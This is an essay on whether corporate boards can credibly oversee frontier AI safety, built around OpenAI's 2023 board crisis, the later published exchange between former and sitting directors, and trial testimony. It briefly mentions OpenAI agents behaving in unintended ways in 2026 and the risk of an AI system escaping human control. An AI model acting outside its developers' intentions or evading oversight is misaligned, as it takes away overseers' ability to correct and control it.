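# Can corporate boards credibly oversee frontier AI safety? The dispute after OpenAI's 2023 crisis

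## What was OpenAI's board supposed to do, and what happened in November 2023?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned to the job five days later. Two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board as part of the settlement. In May 2024 they argued in *The Economist* that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who succeeded them on the board, wrote a reply.

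The dispute is about self-governance, in which a company controls its own risks through its own structure and rules, without binding outside supervision. The board is supposed to exercise most of that control.

### Boards, managers and investors

Shareholders own a corporation, but they do not run it. Delaware law governs the corporate form of OpenAI and many other American companies. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* provides that a corporation's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". In a company of any size, managers run the business under the board's direction. The directors hire a chief executive, who hires the other managers, and the managers decide what to build, whom to employ and when to ship. The directors meet occasionally, ask questions, approve the biggest decisions, and can replace a chief executive they no longer trust.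 Some directors are also managers, while independent directors have no job at the company and no large stake in it.

Directors owe fiduciary duties, meaning that they must use their power for someone else's benefit. In an ordinary company, they serve the investors who fund it. A practitioners' guide, *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), describes the standard rule as a duty to protect the corporation and act in the stockholders' best interests. Directors oversee the managers, and stockholders elect the directors and can vote them out.

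This works well enough when whatever is good for investors is tolerable for everyone else. People who think advanced AI could do grave harm have reason to doubt that this condition will hold. If releasing a risky system earns the company a fortune and most of the danger falls on people who own no shares, a board that serves only investors has no strong reason to stop the release. This concern led to the idea of a mission guardian, a person or body that investors don't choose and that has the power to put a company's social purpose ahead of profit.

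Fried and Reiter (2026), two legal scholars at Harvard, argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that this design depends on three beliefs: that the company should be run partly for society at large, that directors appointed by investors will not do this, and that guardians who answer to nobody can stand in for society. They doubt the third most. They call such guardians "agents without principals" and can find only three firms that have set them over profit-seeking investors with a mission sharply at odds with profit: the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic. They worry that people whom nobody can dismiss, and whose success nobody can measure, may do too little for the mission or do something drastic that damages it.

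### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation funded by donations. It had no stockholders, and its directors chose their own successors. Its mission was and is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms humans, benefits all of humanity.

Donations turned out to be far too small. When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it explained in *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) that it would need billions of dollars for computing power, staff and supercomputers, and that no existing legal form let it raise that much while keeping the mission first. It therefore created a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling and everything above the ceiling belonged to the nonprofit. The ceiling for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could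 take out at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

Because the cap was as high as a hundredfold return, it dealt only with the extreme case in which AGI made so much money that leaving it all to investors would be indefensible. Below the cap, investors wanted profit as much as any other investor does. The nonprofit's control was meant to protect the mission from day to day.

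*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traces that control through a chain of entities. The nonprofit was the sole owner of a small company. That company was the general partner, with the power to manage, of the capped-profit partnership in which employees and outside investors held their interests. The small company was also the appointed manager of a further subsidiary, in which Microsoft had a minority share. Fried and Reiter put that share at 49% and Microsoft's total commitment at up to $13 billion. Microsoft had no seat on the board. From the nonprofit's tax filings, Aprill and colleagues infer that its own interest in this subsidiary was 50% or less. The nonprofit's control therefore came from contracts and its position in the chain, and did not depend on how much of the business it owned.

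Investors signed documents warning that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to, that the duty to the mission came before any duty to generate returns, and that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and only directors without a stake could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

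What, then, did the directors owe, and to whom? On the reading of Aprill and colleagues, their duties ran to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes. Fried and Reiter come to much the same view: the directors appear to have had no obligation except to carry out the mission, without regard for profit. "Appear" is the right word, because the operating agreement of the for-profit company, the document that would settle the details, was never public. But if both groups of scholars are right about the principle, a decision that wiped out the investors could have been a perfectly proper one, provided that the mission called for it. (OpenAI replaced this structure in October 2025. The cap has gone, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation in OpenAI's *Our structure*, controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against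 a stated public purpose.)

In 2019 the board had eight members, three of them employees. By the morning of 17 November 2023 it had six, and the same three insiders made up half of it: Altman; Greg Brockman, a co-founder who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. The outsiders were one vote short of the majority needed to remove Altman as chief executive, and Sutskever joined them.

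### 17 to 22 November 2023

At noon on Friday 17 November, the other directors, except Brockman, told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. OpenAI (2023) said publicly the same day, in *OpenAI announces leadership transition*, that after a "deliberative review process" the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The announcement said Brockman would step down as chair but keep his job, but he resigned in protest. Microsoft learned of the board's decision a few minutes before the public did.

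The board did not say what Altman had been less than candid about. O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*, reported for the Associated Press that this refusal to give specifics led to a weekend of conflict inside the company and growing pressure from investors. Without an explanation from the board, press accounts portrayed the directors as safety-minded and Altman as in a hurry to sell products. Toner later denied that the board had wanted to slow the company's work, writing on 29 November that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company".

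Over the weekend Microsoft, the venture firm Thrive Capital and other investors pressed for Altman's return, and OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board to bring him back. Fried and Reiter cite a *New York Times* account in which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that its destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. The investors had received a similar warning in their own paperwork.

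On Sunday 19 November the board appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the livestreaming site Twitch. The four remaining directors told employees in a memo that they stood by the dismissal as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Within hours Microsoft announced it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team, and it later promised a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

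On Monday 20 November, most OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Fried and Reiter count 700 signatures out of 770 employees, while a press report cited by Aprill and colleagues puts the share at 95%; the figure depends on when the signatures were counted. Murati, whom the board had appointed three days earlier, signed. So did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal, leaving three of the four directors who had made the decision to defend it.

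Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair a new board. Its other members would be Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman did not rejoin it until March 2024.

The formal handover came a week later. In messages to staff published as *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* (Altman and Taylor, 2023), Altman thanked Toner and McCauley for their effort, and Taylor promised a "qualified, diverse Board" with experience ranging from technology to safety and policy. Microsoft gained a non-voting board observer. Taylor also promised an independent review of the events, and in December he and Summers, acting as a two-person committee, chose the law firm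 WilmerHale to conduct it.

### Four tests of credible oversight

Whether the board's oversight was credible is a more useful question than who behaved well in those five days, because it applies to any AI company's board in any year. Oversight is credible when the directors are informed, competent and able to refuse management, and when outsiders can check their work.

Being informed is the first condition because boards are unlikely to meet it. Information asymmetry, the gap between what managers know about a company and what its directors or regulators know, persists because directors and regulators get most of their information from the managers they are supposed to check. An informed board hears about serious safety problems in time to act, including those that make the chief executive look bad, and has some way to learn of them that doesn't depend on the chief executive. OpenAI's board's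 public reason for dismissing Altman was, in effect, that he had not kept it informed. Most of the evidence on whether this complaint was fair came out afterwards.

Directors need the competence to interpret safety information as well as access to it. A director who receives every test result on a new model's ability to help with a cyberattack still has to judge whether the tests were hard enough, whether the testers tried to get the dangerous behaviour out of the model, and what it means that they did not find it. That takes technical knowledge and the time to apply it, and having run a big company is at best a partial substitute. Competence can also conflict with independence, since many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, or did until recently.

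A board overseeing safety also needs the power to refuse. OpenAI's directors had about as much formal authority, the legal right to decide, as company law offers. No investor could vote them out, and their duty was to the mission. But a board can have formal authority without real authority, which is effective control over what happens. A board that can refuse should be able to delay a release, demand another round of tests or turn down a deal, and still be in place a week later. OpenAI's board used the bluntest form of refusal, dismissing its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the dismissal did not last.

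The remaining test is whether outsiders can check that the board is doing its job. The public needs this test most, and a company can most easily neglect it. A diligent board and a docile one can look the same to outsiders unless they have published reasons, documents, or an independent audit, in which people who do not answer to management check the company's safety claims. In November 2023, outsiders had a one-line reason with no details, and they could not read the operating agreement.

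It was also unclear who could have made the board do more. According to Aprill and colleagues, Delaware's attorney general, who regulates charitable assets there, had the most direct power to make the directors perform their duties, and California's might have had some too. The federal tax authority is concerned with whether a charity pursues a valid exempt purpose, and much less with whether it pursues the particular purpose in its founding papers. Directors who had lost their seats might have been able to sue, though Aprill and colleagues doubted they would be willing to. It was uncertain whether anyone else could bring a claim. They also judged that Delaware is "remarkably hands-off" with its nonprofits and that the regulators' budgets are small.

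## What did the former directors argue, and how did the sitting directors reply?

*The Economist* published the former directors' article on Sunday 26 May 2024, six months after they had left OpenAI's board, and the sitting directors' reply the following Thursday. The two sides argued about how Altman had treated the old board and about whether any AI company can police itself. Much of the confusion in the exchange comes from both sides tending to use Altman's conduct to settle the second question.

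### The article of 26 May

McCauley joined OpenAI's board in 2018 and Toner in 2021, both "cautiously optimistic" that its structure could become a blueprint for other companies. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote that they now believed "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and that governments therefore had to start building effective regulation at once.

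The former directors argued that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely and ethically, it was OpenAI. Its nonprofit had kept control when investors came in, and the nonprofit's board was responsible for holding the business to the mission. Nobody had tried this before, and they had thought it worth trying, but "unfortunately it didn't work." They reasoned that companies with weaker safeguards could hardly expect to do better.

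The former directors cited Altman's conduct as evidence that self-governance had not worked. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board member gives her reasons for Sam Altman's short-lived dismissal* (2024) quotes their central claim, that the board had become less and less able to uphold the mission because of "long-standing patterns of behaviour exhibited by Mr Altman". They believed that these patterns had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols". Unnamed senior leaders had told the board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying" and that some of his behaviour amounted to psychological abuse. The former directors stood by the dismissal. Kachwala's Reuters report, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, quotes their view that the board's duty was to "provide independent oversight and protect the company's public-interest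 mission".

The former directors argued that events after they left confirmed their view. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the affair, had concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, but the former directors complained that OpenAI had neither explained how the firm reached that conclusion nor shared its report, even with employees. Altman was back on the board, and senior people who worked on safety were leaving. Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted to govern* (2024) quotes them as writing that these developments "bode ill for the OpenAI experiment in self-governance". Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the team researching long-term dangers such as an AI system escaping human control, had both left that month, and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

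The last part of the article argues for government regulation. Many investors and politicians wanted Washington to leave AI alone, as it had largely left the internet alone in the 1990s. The Digital Speaker's *The Illusion of Self-Governance in AI and the Need for Regulation* (2024), a summary on a technology commentary site, reports the former directors' reply that the early internet also brought misinformation, the exploitation of children and a crisis in young people's mental health, and that the lack of early rules made these worse. They cited seat belts, safe milk and accessible buildings as regulation that worked. They accepted that people inside the companies were making sincere efforts, but argued that nobody could enforce those efforts without outside oversight.

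They asked in particular for transparency requirements, which would oblige companies to tell the government what they are building and how they handle its risks. They also asked for incident tracking, which would give officials a running record of what goes wrong that no single company has reason to compile. Toner had gone further in a 2024 TED talk. The technology news site OODA Loop reported that she proposed incident reporting like the kind that follows a plane crash, and AI auditors with access to the companies' work, so that the companies "aren't just grading their own homework".

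Toner and McCauley also warned that badly designed laws could hold back competition and innovation by burdening smaller companies. They said policymakers had to write the rules independently of the leading AI companies and watch for loopholes, regulatory "moats" that protect early movers from competitors, and regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy*, describe capture as a process in which an industry co-opts regulation so that it puts private welfare ahead of the public's.

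The argument that governments must act because self-governance failed assumes that governments would do better. The historical examples are meant to support that assumption, but in all of them the harm was familiar and officials could count it, as with crash deaths or illness from bad milk. The former directors worried more about systems more powerful than any that existed in 2024, so there was no harm yet to count. That may be why they put transparency and incident tracking first, since those measures mostly provide information.

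### The reply of 30 May

Taylor and Summers began by saying that they did not accept the former directors' claims about events at OpenAI. They wrote that the old board had asked them to serve on the new one, and that their first act had been to commission an outside review. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reports that, by their account, the review covered 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews, including some with former directors and executives. Taylor and Summers added that they had carefully weighed the "ample input" Toner and McCauley gave the review.

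The sitting directors based their main rebuttal on WilmerHale's review. They wrote that its findings rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. They quoted its conclusion that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners.

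The sitting directors also wrote that they had dealt with OpenAI almost every day for six months, and that Altman had been "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and had worked well with his managers. They regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the review had examined thoroughly. In a podcast interview that week, she had said that the old board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. They replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a research project, using GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

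The sitting directors wrote that the board was "taking commensurate steps" on safety. Two days earlier, as it began training its next model, OpenAI had announced a Safety and Security Committee led by directors. They also cited the voluntary safety commitments that OpenAI had made to the White House. They agreed that AI needs effective regulation, and said that OpenAI had talked with officials around the world and that Altman had "implored" lawmakers to regulate.

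Neither pair of directors offered much evidence that readers could check. The former directors relied on unnamed executives and on incidents that Toner said she could not fully describe. The sitting directors relied on a report that OpenAI had not published. Readers with no prior view of Altman had only one pair's word against the other's, a poor outcome for an organisation whose legal purpose was public benefit.

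### Did the reply meet the charge?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, argued in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that Taylor and Summers had refuted something the old board never claimed and avoided its actual complaint. The board's public reason for removing Altman in November 2023 was his lack of candour, not an immediate danger from a product. Fan and Nguyen, in a law review article about the affair, quote the sentence that followed, which said the board "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI". Marcus noted that the word "candour" appears nowhere in Taylor and Summers's reply, which mentions trust only in connection with software. The reply also left out the "breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman that OpenAI's own summary of the WilmerHale review had mentioned.

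Marcus is right about the omission. It is serious because a lawyer's finding that the dismissal was not about product safety is what one would expect if it was about honesty. His straw man charge is less fair, because Taylor and Summers did not invent the connection with safety. Toner and McCauley had themselves written, in an article about why AI companies need regulating, that Altman's behaviour undermined internal safety protocols. Taylor and Summers denied that a particular safety worry had forced the dismissal. The former directors had argued that a board that cannot trust its chief executive's account of the safety process cannot tell whether the process works, which is a looser claim and harder to refute.

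Marcus also argues that Altman's actions must have contributed to the breakdown in trust, because OpenAI never said the old board had imagined it. This inference is hasty, since a company that has just reinstated its chief executive and wants the dispute to end has reasons to choose neutral words whatever its lawyers found.

The testimony that Altman was "highly forthcoming" deserves more attention than it got, since it is the only first-hand evidence in the reply. It covers December 2023 to May 2024, but the accusation concerned the years before. Altman had just lost his job for a few days over what a board said he had kept from it, and he now faced a new chair whom the whole industry was watching. A chief executive in that position would probably be forthcoming for six months whether or not he had been before.

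Directors also do not usually notice when a manager has withheld something from them. Frequent contact helps, because it gives them more chances to catch a contradiction, and near-daily contact is far more than most boards have. But it helps less if that contact is with the managers whose candour is in doubt, and Taylor and Summers did not say how much of what they heard came from anyone else.

An episode from the same month shows that even a candid chief executive may not be enough for effective oversight. Former staff had revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements restrained them from criticising the company and put their vested equity at risk. Altman confirmed this, and Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying, "I did not know this was happening and I should have." Critics doubted him because he had signed documents that allowed the practice. But if he was telling the truth, he could have answered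 the new directors' every question fully and honestly, and they still would not have learned that the company was using former employees' equity to discourage them from criticising it.

Even if Altman has been fully open with every director since 2023, that would not refute the former directors' general claim, which is about incentives. An honest chief executive can tell the board that a rival is about to release a competing model, that delay will cost billions, and that he wants to launch next week. The board then has all the information it needs but still faces the pressure that Toner and McCauley described.

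### From one company to an industry

Toner and McCauley generalised from a single case, but they chose the one they thought most favourable to self-governance, which strengthens their argument. They claimed only that self-governance cannot *reliably* withstand profit pressure, so someone could agree with them and still believe that it sometimes can, with good people and some luck.

A single failure should make people much less confident in structures as protective as OpenAI's, but far from certain that they are unreliable. Suppose such structures hold up either 90% of the time or only 50% of the time, and that a person starts out thinking the two equally probable. The first structure anyone tries would have a 10% chance of failing at the higher rate and a 50% chance at the lower one, so seeing it fail should raise the person's confidence in the lower rate from 50% to about 83%. A shift this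 large is justified only if the failure had causes that other companies share.

The former directors' argument also depends on OpenAI having been the best case. It was in its legal form, but a company's safeguards also include its people and routines, and OpenAI's were weaker. Insiders held half the board seats, and the company depended heavily on Microsoft's money. Three days after the dismissal, Fortune (2023) called the board "fairly small and inexperienced". The governance experts who spoke to the magazine disagreed about whether the model could ever have worked. Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown's business school thought the nonprofit structure made sense given OpenAI's strategy, but added that "perhaps the pressure to monetize this technology is just too great".

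A defender of self-governance could reasonably reply that OpenAI combined an excellent legal structure with a thin board, and that nobody has yet tried the structure with a strong one. A company could appoint more outside directors, give them their own staff, and prepare for a fight with its chief executive. But this reply applies to very few companies, because Anthropic is the only other frontier developer that has tried anything comparable. At Google or Meta, directors answer to shareholders, and no body above them is charged with protecting a mission. Toner and McCauley's inference from OpenAI's failure is therefore stronger for companies like these than for a better-staffed OpenAI.

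### Profit, Altman or the board's silence

Over several years, OpenAI's directors stopped getting information they could trust. When they acted, their decision was undone within five days. Toner and McCauley gave profit as the general explanation, but most of the specific facts they reported were about Altman. The Decoder, in its article on the sitting directors' reply, *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*, took the former directors' main point to be that Altman's personality was wrong for the job. On that reading, the remedy is a better chief executive, and their case has no bearing on whether regulation is needed.

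At first sight, profit does not explain why Altman would mislead his board, since he had told the US Senate under oath that he held no equity in OpenAI. One of Toner's most serious accusations is that he lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper criticising OpenAI's safety practices, which, if true, looks like a struggle over power.

In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, Toner has since said that the board's learning of ChatGPT from Twitter shows how fast these companies make decisions under competitive pressure. On this account, a rush to release products leaves a board uninformed whoever is in charge. That is a plausible explanation of the ChatGPT episode, and it would apply to every company in the race. But haste explains only why people forget to tell a board things, not why they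 would tell it falsehoods, so it doesn't account for the alleged lies about her paper or her claim that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

Money explains the five days much better. Microsoft's job offer turned the staff's protest into an ultimatum, because they could continue the same work at Microsoft and leave the nonprofit in control of a company with hardly any employees.

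But the obvious criticism of the old board is that it lost because it refused to explain itself. In a commentary written that week, the Swiss business school IMD found "an air of desperate amateurishness" in the whole affair. Nearly everyone who has written about the episode agrees that the directors needed to give reasons and did not, and it is hard to see why staff should have trusted a one-line accusation against a man they worked for.

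Giving reasons might not have been enough to keep the staff's support. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, knew the reasons as well as anybody and still signed the staff's letter. So did Murati, who had complaints of her own. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her sworn testimony that Altman had once falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review. Both believed something was wrong, yet by Monday they had concluded that the company would not survive without him. A frank statement on the Friday might have kept others from signing, but we can't know. The board's silence only partly explains its defeat. It lost the staff's sympathy by failing to explain itself, and the investors' money made that loss fatal.

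The best evidence for the former directors' general claim that profit defeats self-governance is how the company reversed their decision. But most of their article in *The Economist* was about the years before that.

### What both sides accept

The sitting directors, Taylor and Summers, rejected the former directors' account of OpenAI, but Kachwala reports for Reuters that they agreed with Toner and McCauley that AI requires effective regulation. In doing so they accepted much of the former directors' conclusion, because if AI needs effective regulation, a well-run board is not enough, even at OpenAI. The two sides still disagreed about how far the public could rely on OpenAI's board until regulation was in place.

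The two sides also did not dispute whether a specific product danger had triggered the dismissal. Toner had said in 2023 that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and WilmerHale's finding is compatible with that.

The two sides agreed on regulation less than it first appears. According to Business Insider, Taylor and Summers wrote that OpenAI supports "effective regulation of artificial general intelligence", a technology that OpenAI did not claim to have built. Toner and McCauley wanted companies to disclose what they were doing, starting in 2024. Altman had favoured an international agency and had been calling for some kind of regulation since 2015, but he had also said that he was "super nervous about regulatory overreach". In February 2024 he proposed a "regulatory sandbox", in which people would experiment with the technology and then write rules based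 on what had gone really wrong and really right. A company could sincerely hold all these views and still oppose a particular bill.

The former directors' article, which warned about capture, appeared a month after the US Department of Homeland Security set up a board to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure. Several of the board's 22 members ran large technology companies, including Altman, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sundar Pichai of Google's parent, Alphabet. AI ethicists told the technology site Ars Technica that they feared the board would favour industry over safety. Taylor and Summers presented Altman's pleas to lawmakers as evidence of good faith, but Toner and McCauley would have seen them as a reason for lawmakers to take advice from other people too.

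### Where the authors stand now

Toner has kept her conclusion but changed some of her reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed its newest model and paused training after agents built on its models had repeatedly behaved in ways the company did not intend. NPR interviewed Toner the next morning, and WBOI published the transcript as *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She called the delay a good decision. When the host asked how seriously OpenAI had taken safety, she declined to single it out, saying that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI were in the same race and would all say they wanted to do it properly. She asked whether the public could trust them to do so with "a competitor breathing down their neck".

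The delay is evidence against the strongest version of her old claim, because a company with a great deal of money at stake held back a product though no law required it to. It is weaker evidence against the version she published, which was about reliability, because the company held back only after the incidents had begun.

Toner's proposals are also more specific than they were in 2024. The host raised smaller AI companies' complaint that the giants wanted regulation to freeze out competitors. She thought scepticism about the big companies' chief executives was reasonable, and said the rules should be strictest for the largest companies at the cutting edge and leave others room to catch up. The largest companies would have to disclose more about their work and admit independent auditors. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had promised to let auditors in voluntarily, but she pointed out that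 invited auditors are "a little bit at the mercy of the company". She wanted the law to protect auditors' access and the government, at a minimum, to certify them, as she said happens in aviation and car safety. Her answer addresses the design of the rules but not who will write them, which was the original worry about capture.

On 4 November 2026, she spoke to Nilay Patel on *Decoder*, a podcast from the technology site The Verge. According to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), a Spanish-language report of the conversation, Patel asked whether she would vote the same way again. She said that of course she would, and that the directors had known it would be painful. On whether Altman can be trusted, she said that her position was clear, and that if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, we are in a pretty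 bad way. She therefore argues for different structures that involve more people and more points of view.

Toner's later argument is better than the one she and McCauley published in 2024. They blamed profit but gave evidence about Altman, so a reader could accept all of that evidence and still doubt that profit was to blame. The later argument does not depend on Altman's character. Oversight that works only while the chief executive is honest with the board fails in the very case people want it for, and Taylor and Summers's good opinion of Altman does not answer that objection. However, the argument does not by itself show that government regulation is needed. "Different structures" could include a stronger board, and a supporter of self-governance could accept her premise and ask for one.

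She does not advocate restriction in general. In the same interview she criticised people in the AI safety community who call certain capabilities too dangerous to spread, because she thinks they underrate society's ability to adapt. NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* reports that she told Fox News no single kill switch could deal with an out-of-control AI system. She also rejected the argument that American companies must go ahead with something "incredibly dangerous" because China otherwise will, which is the same reasoning the companies apply to their competitors.

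Metz (2025), in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*, reported on 19 November 2025 that Summers was leaving the board as part of a wider withdrawal from public roles, after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. His departure was unrelated to the dispute over Altman, but it removed one of the two directors who had publicly vouched for Altman's openness.

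## What does the later evidence show about the disputed facts?

Since the exchange in *The Economist*, most of the people involved have testified under oath in a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and provided most of its early money, sued Altman, Brockman and the company in 2024, claiming that they had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich themselves. *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was untrustworthy, so they asked many witnesses about his dismissal.

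The jury in Musk's lawsuit never ruled on whether Altman had been honest with his directors. On 18 May 2026 it found that Musk had sued after the legal deadline, known as the statute of limitations. Even if the jury had ruled on the substance of the case, it would have been deciding what OpenAI's leaders owed to Musk and to the charity he had funded, and it could have done so without deciding whether Altman had been honest with the board.

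The testimony is still better evidence than anything available in 2024, because the witnesses risked perjury charges and faced hostile lawyers. But some had reasons to favor one side. Murati now runs her own AI company. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Sutskever had reasons to favor either side. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a record of his sworn pretrial testimony on 1 October 2025, shows that he had founded a new AI company, still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Because he could lose money by damaging OpenAI, his evidence against Altman is somewhat more believable.

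### Did the outside review settle it?

The sitting directors based their case on the WilmerHale review, which drew on dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers examined the management and governance complaints that had reached the old board, as well as other issues they found.

The lawyers found that a breakdown in trust, not product safety, had led to the dismissal, and they criticised how the directors carried it out. The board had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. Sutskever's deposition supports this account. He called the process "rushed", blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters", and said he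 had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

The lawyers supported the former directors on one point. They concluded that the board's public post of 17 November, which called Altman "not consistently candid", accurately described the board's reasons for dismissing him. The published summary does not address whether the directors were right about him.

The lawyers' best-known finding is that the old board "acted within its broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This endorses Altman less strongly than it seems to, because boards can dismiss a chief executive for almost any reason but very rarely have to. A chief executive could therefore mislead his directors several times without his conduct "mandating" removal. If the lawyers thought that lying to a board about important matters would mandate removal, they must have found no such lies. Outsiders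 cannot tell, because OpenAI did not explain what standard the lawyers had applied.

OpenAI published only this summary, a few paragraphs long. *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that no written report had come out, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, but another person involved disputed that. So outsiders know how many documents the lawyers read but don't know which incidents they investigated, what Altman said about those incidents, or whether the lawyers thought any of his statements to the board were false.

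There is also some reason to question how independent the new board was when it judged Altman. He testified that he had agreed to return only if the old board left and OpenAI got a new one that was "stable" and "would work with me" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sutskever, however, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, although he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

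D'Angelo's position is better evidence in Altman's favour. He knew the accusations and had voted for the dismissal, and Sutskever thought D'Angelo was probably the one who had asked him to put the case against Altman in writing. Yet D'Angelo stayed on the new board, which unanimously concluded that Altman was the right leader. He may have decided that the accusations were wrong, or that they were true but OpenAI needed Altman anyway.

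The review established the old board's motive, but it did not publicly resolve whether Altman had misled the directors, which was their main complaint.

### Was the dismissal about safety?

Both sides accepted in 2024 that fear of a particular product did not drive the dismissal. In *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), an episode of the podcast The TED AI Show, Toner rejected speculation that a technical advance had frightened the board, as Hetzner (2024) reported for Fortune in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She similarly told the Oakland jury that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. McCauley testified to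 much the same "buckets of concerns", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026): resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had brought to the board.

But one of the alleged lies was about a safety check. Before the vote, Sutskever sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", meaning Mira Murati and Jason Kwon, the executive who later warned the directors against letting the company die. The DSB was OpenAI's deployment safety board, the internal group that reviewed new models before release. The dispute was about whether GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023, needed the DSB's review.

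The same episode could count as a complaint about honesty or about safety. The title of Sutskever's section suggests that he saw it as a matter of honesty, but at the trial he connected the two. According to an account carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, he testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building AGI safely.

OpenAI's lawyers have hinted at a different motive. At the deposition, they asked Sutskever about Toner's links to people connected with Anthropic, and whether anyone had proposed a merger of the two companies. He said someone had proposed one on the weekend after the dismissal, and that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which company approached the other first. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and as he remembered it, Toner was the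 most supportive. The talks ended almost at once over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

This is the best evidence for the view that a cautious faction was trying to take OpenAI away from its management, and it suggests that some directors would have accepted a drastic outcome. Sutskever also named Toner as the director who had told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. But he placed the merger talks after the dismissal, when the board had just lost its chief executive, its senior staff were in revolt, and it had an obvious reason to look for someone who could run the company.

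Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, waiting until most directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. A series of departures from the board created that majority. His wish to remove Altman therefore came before both the GPT-4 Turbo episode and the paper by Toner that angered Altman in October 2023. Those events may have persuaded the outside directors, but they can't have started the effort to remove Altman.

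### Was the board misled?

Toner said on the podcast that Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company, and in some cases lied outright. The evidence is much better for the withholding than for the lying.

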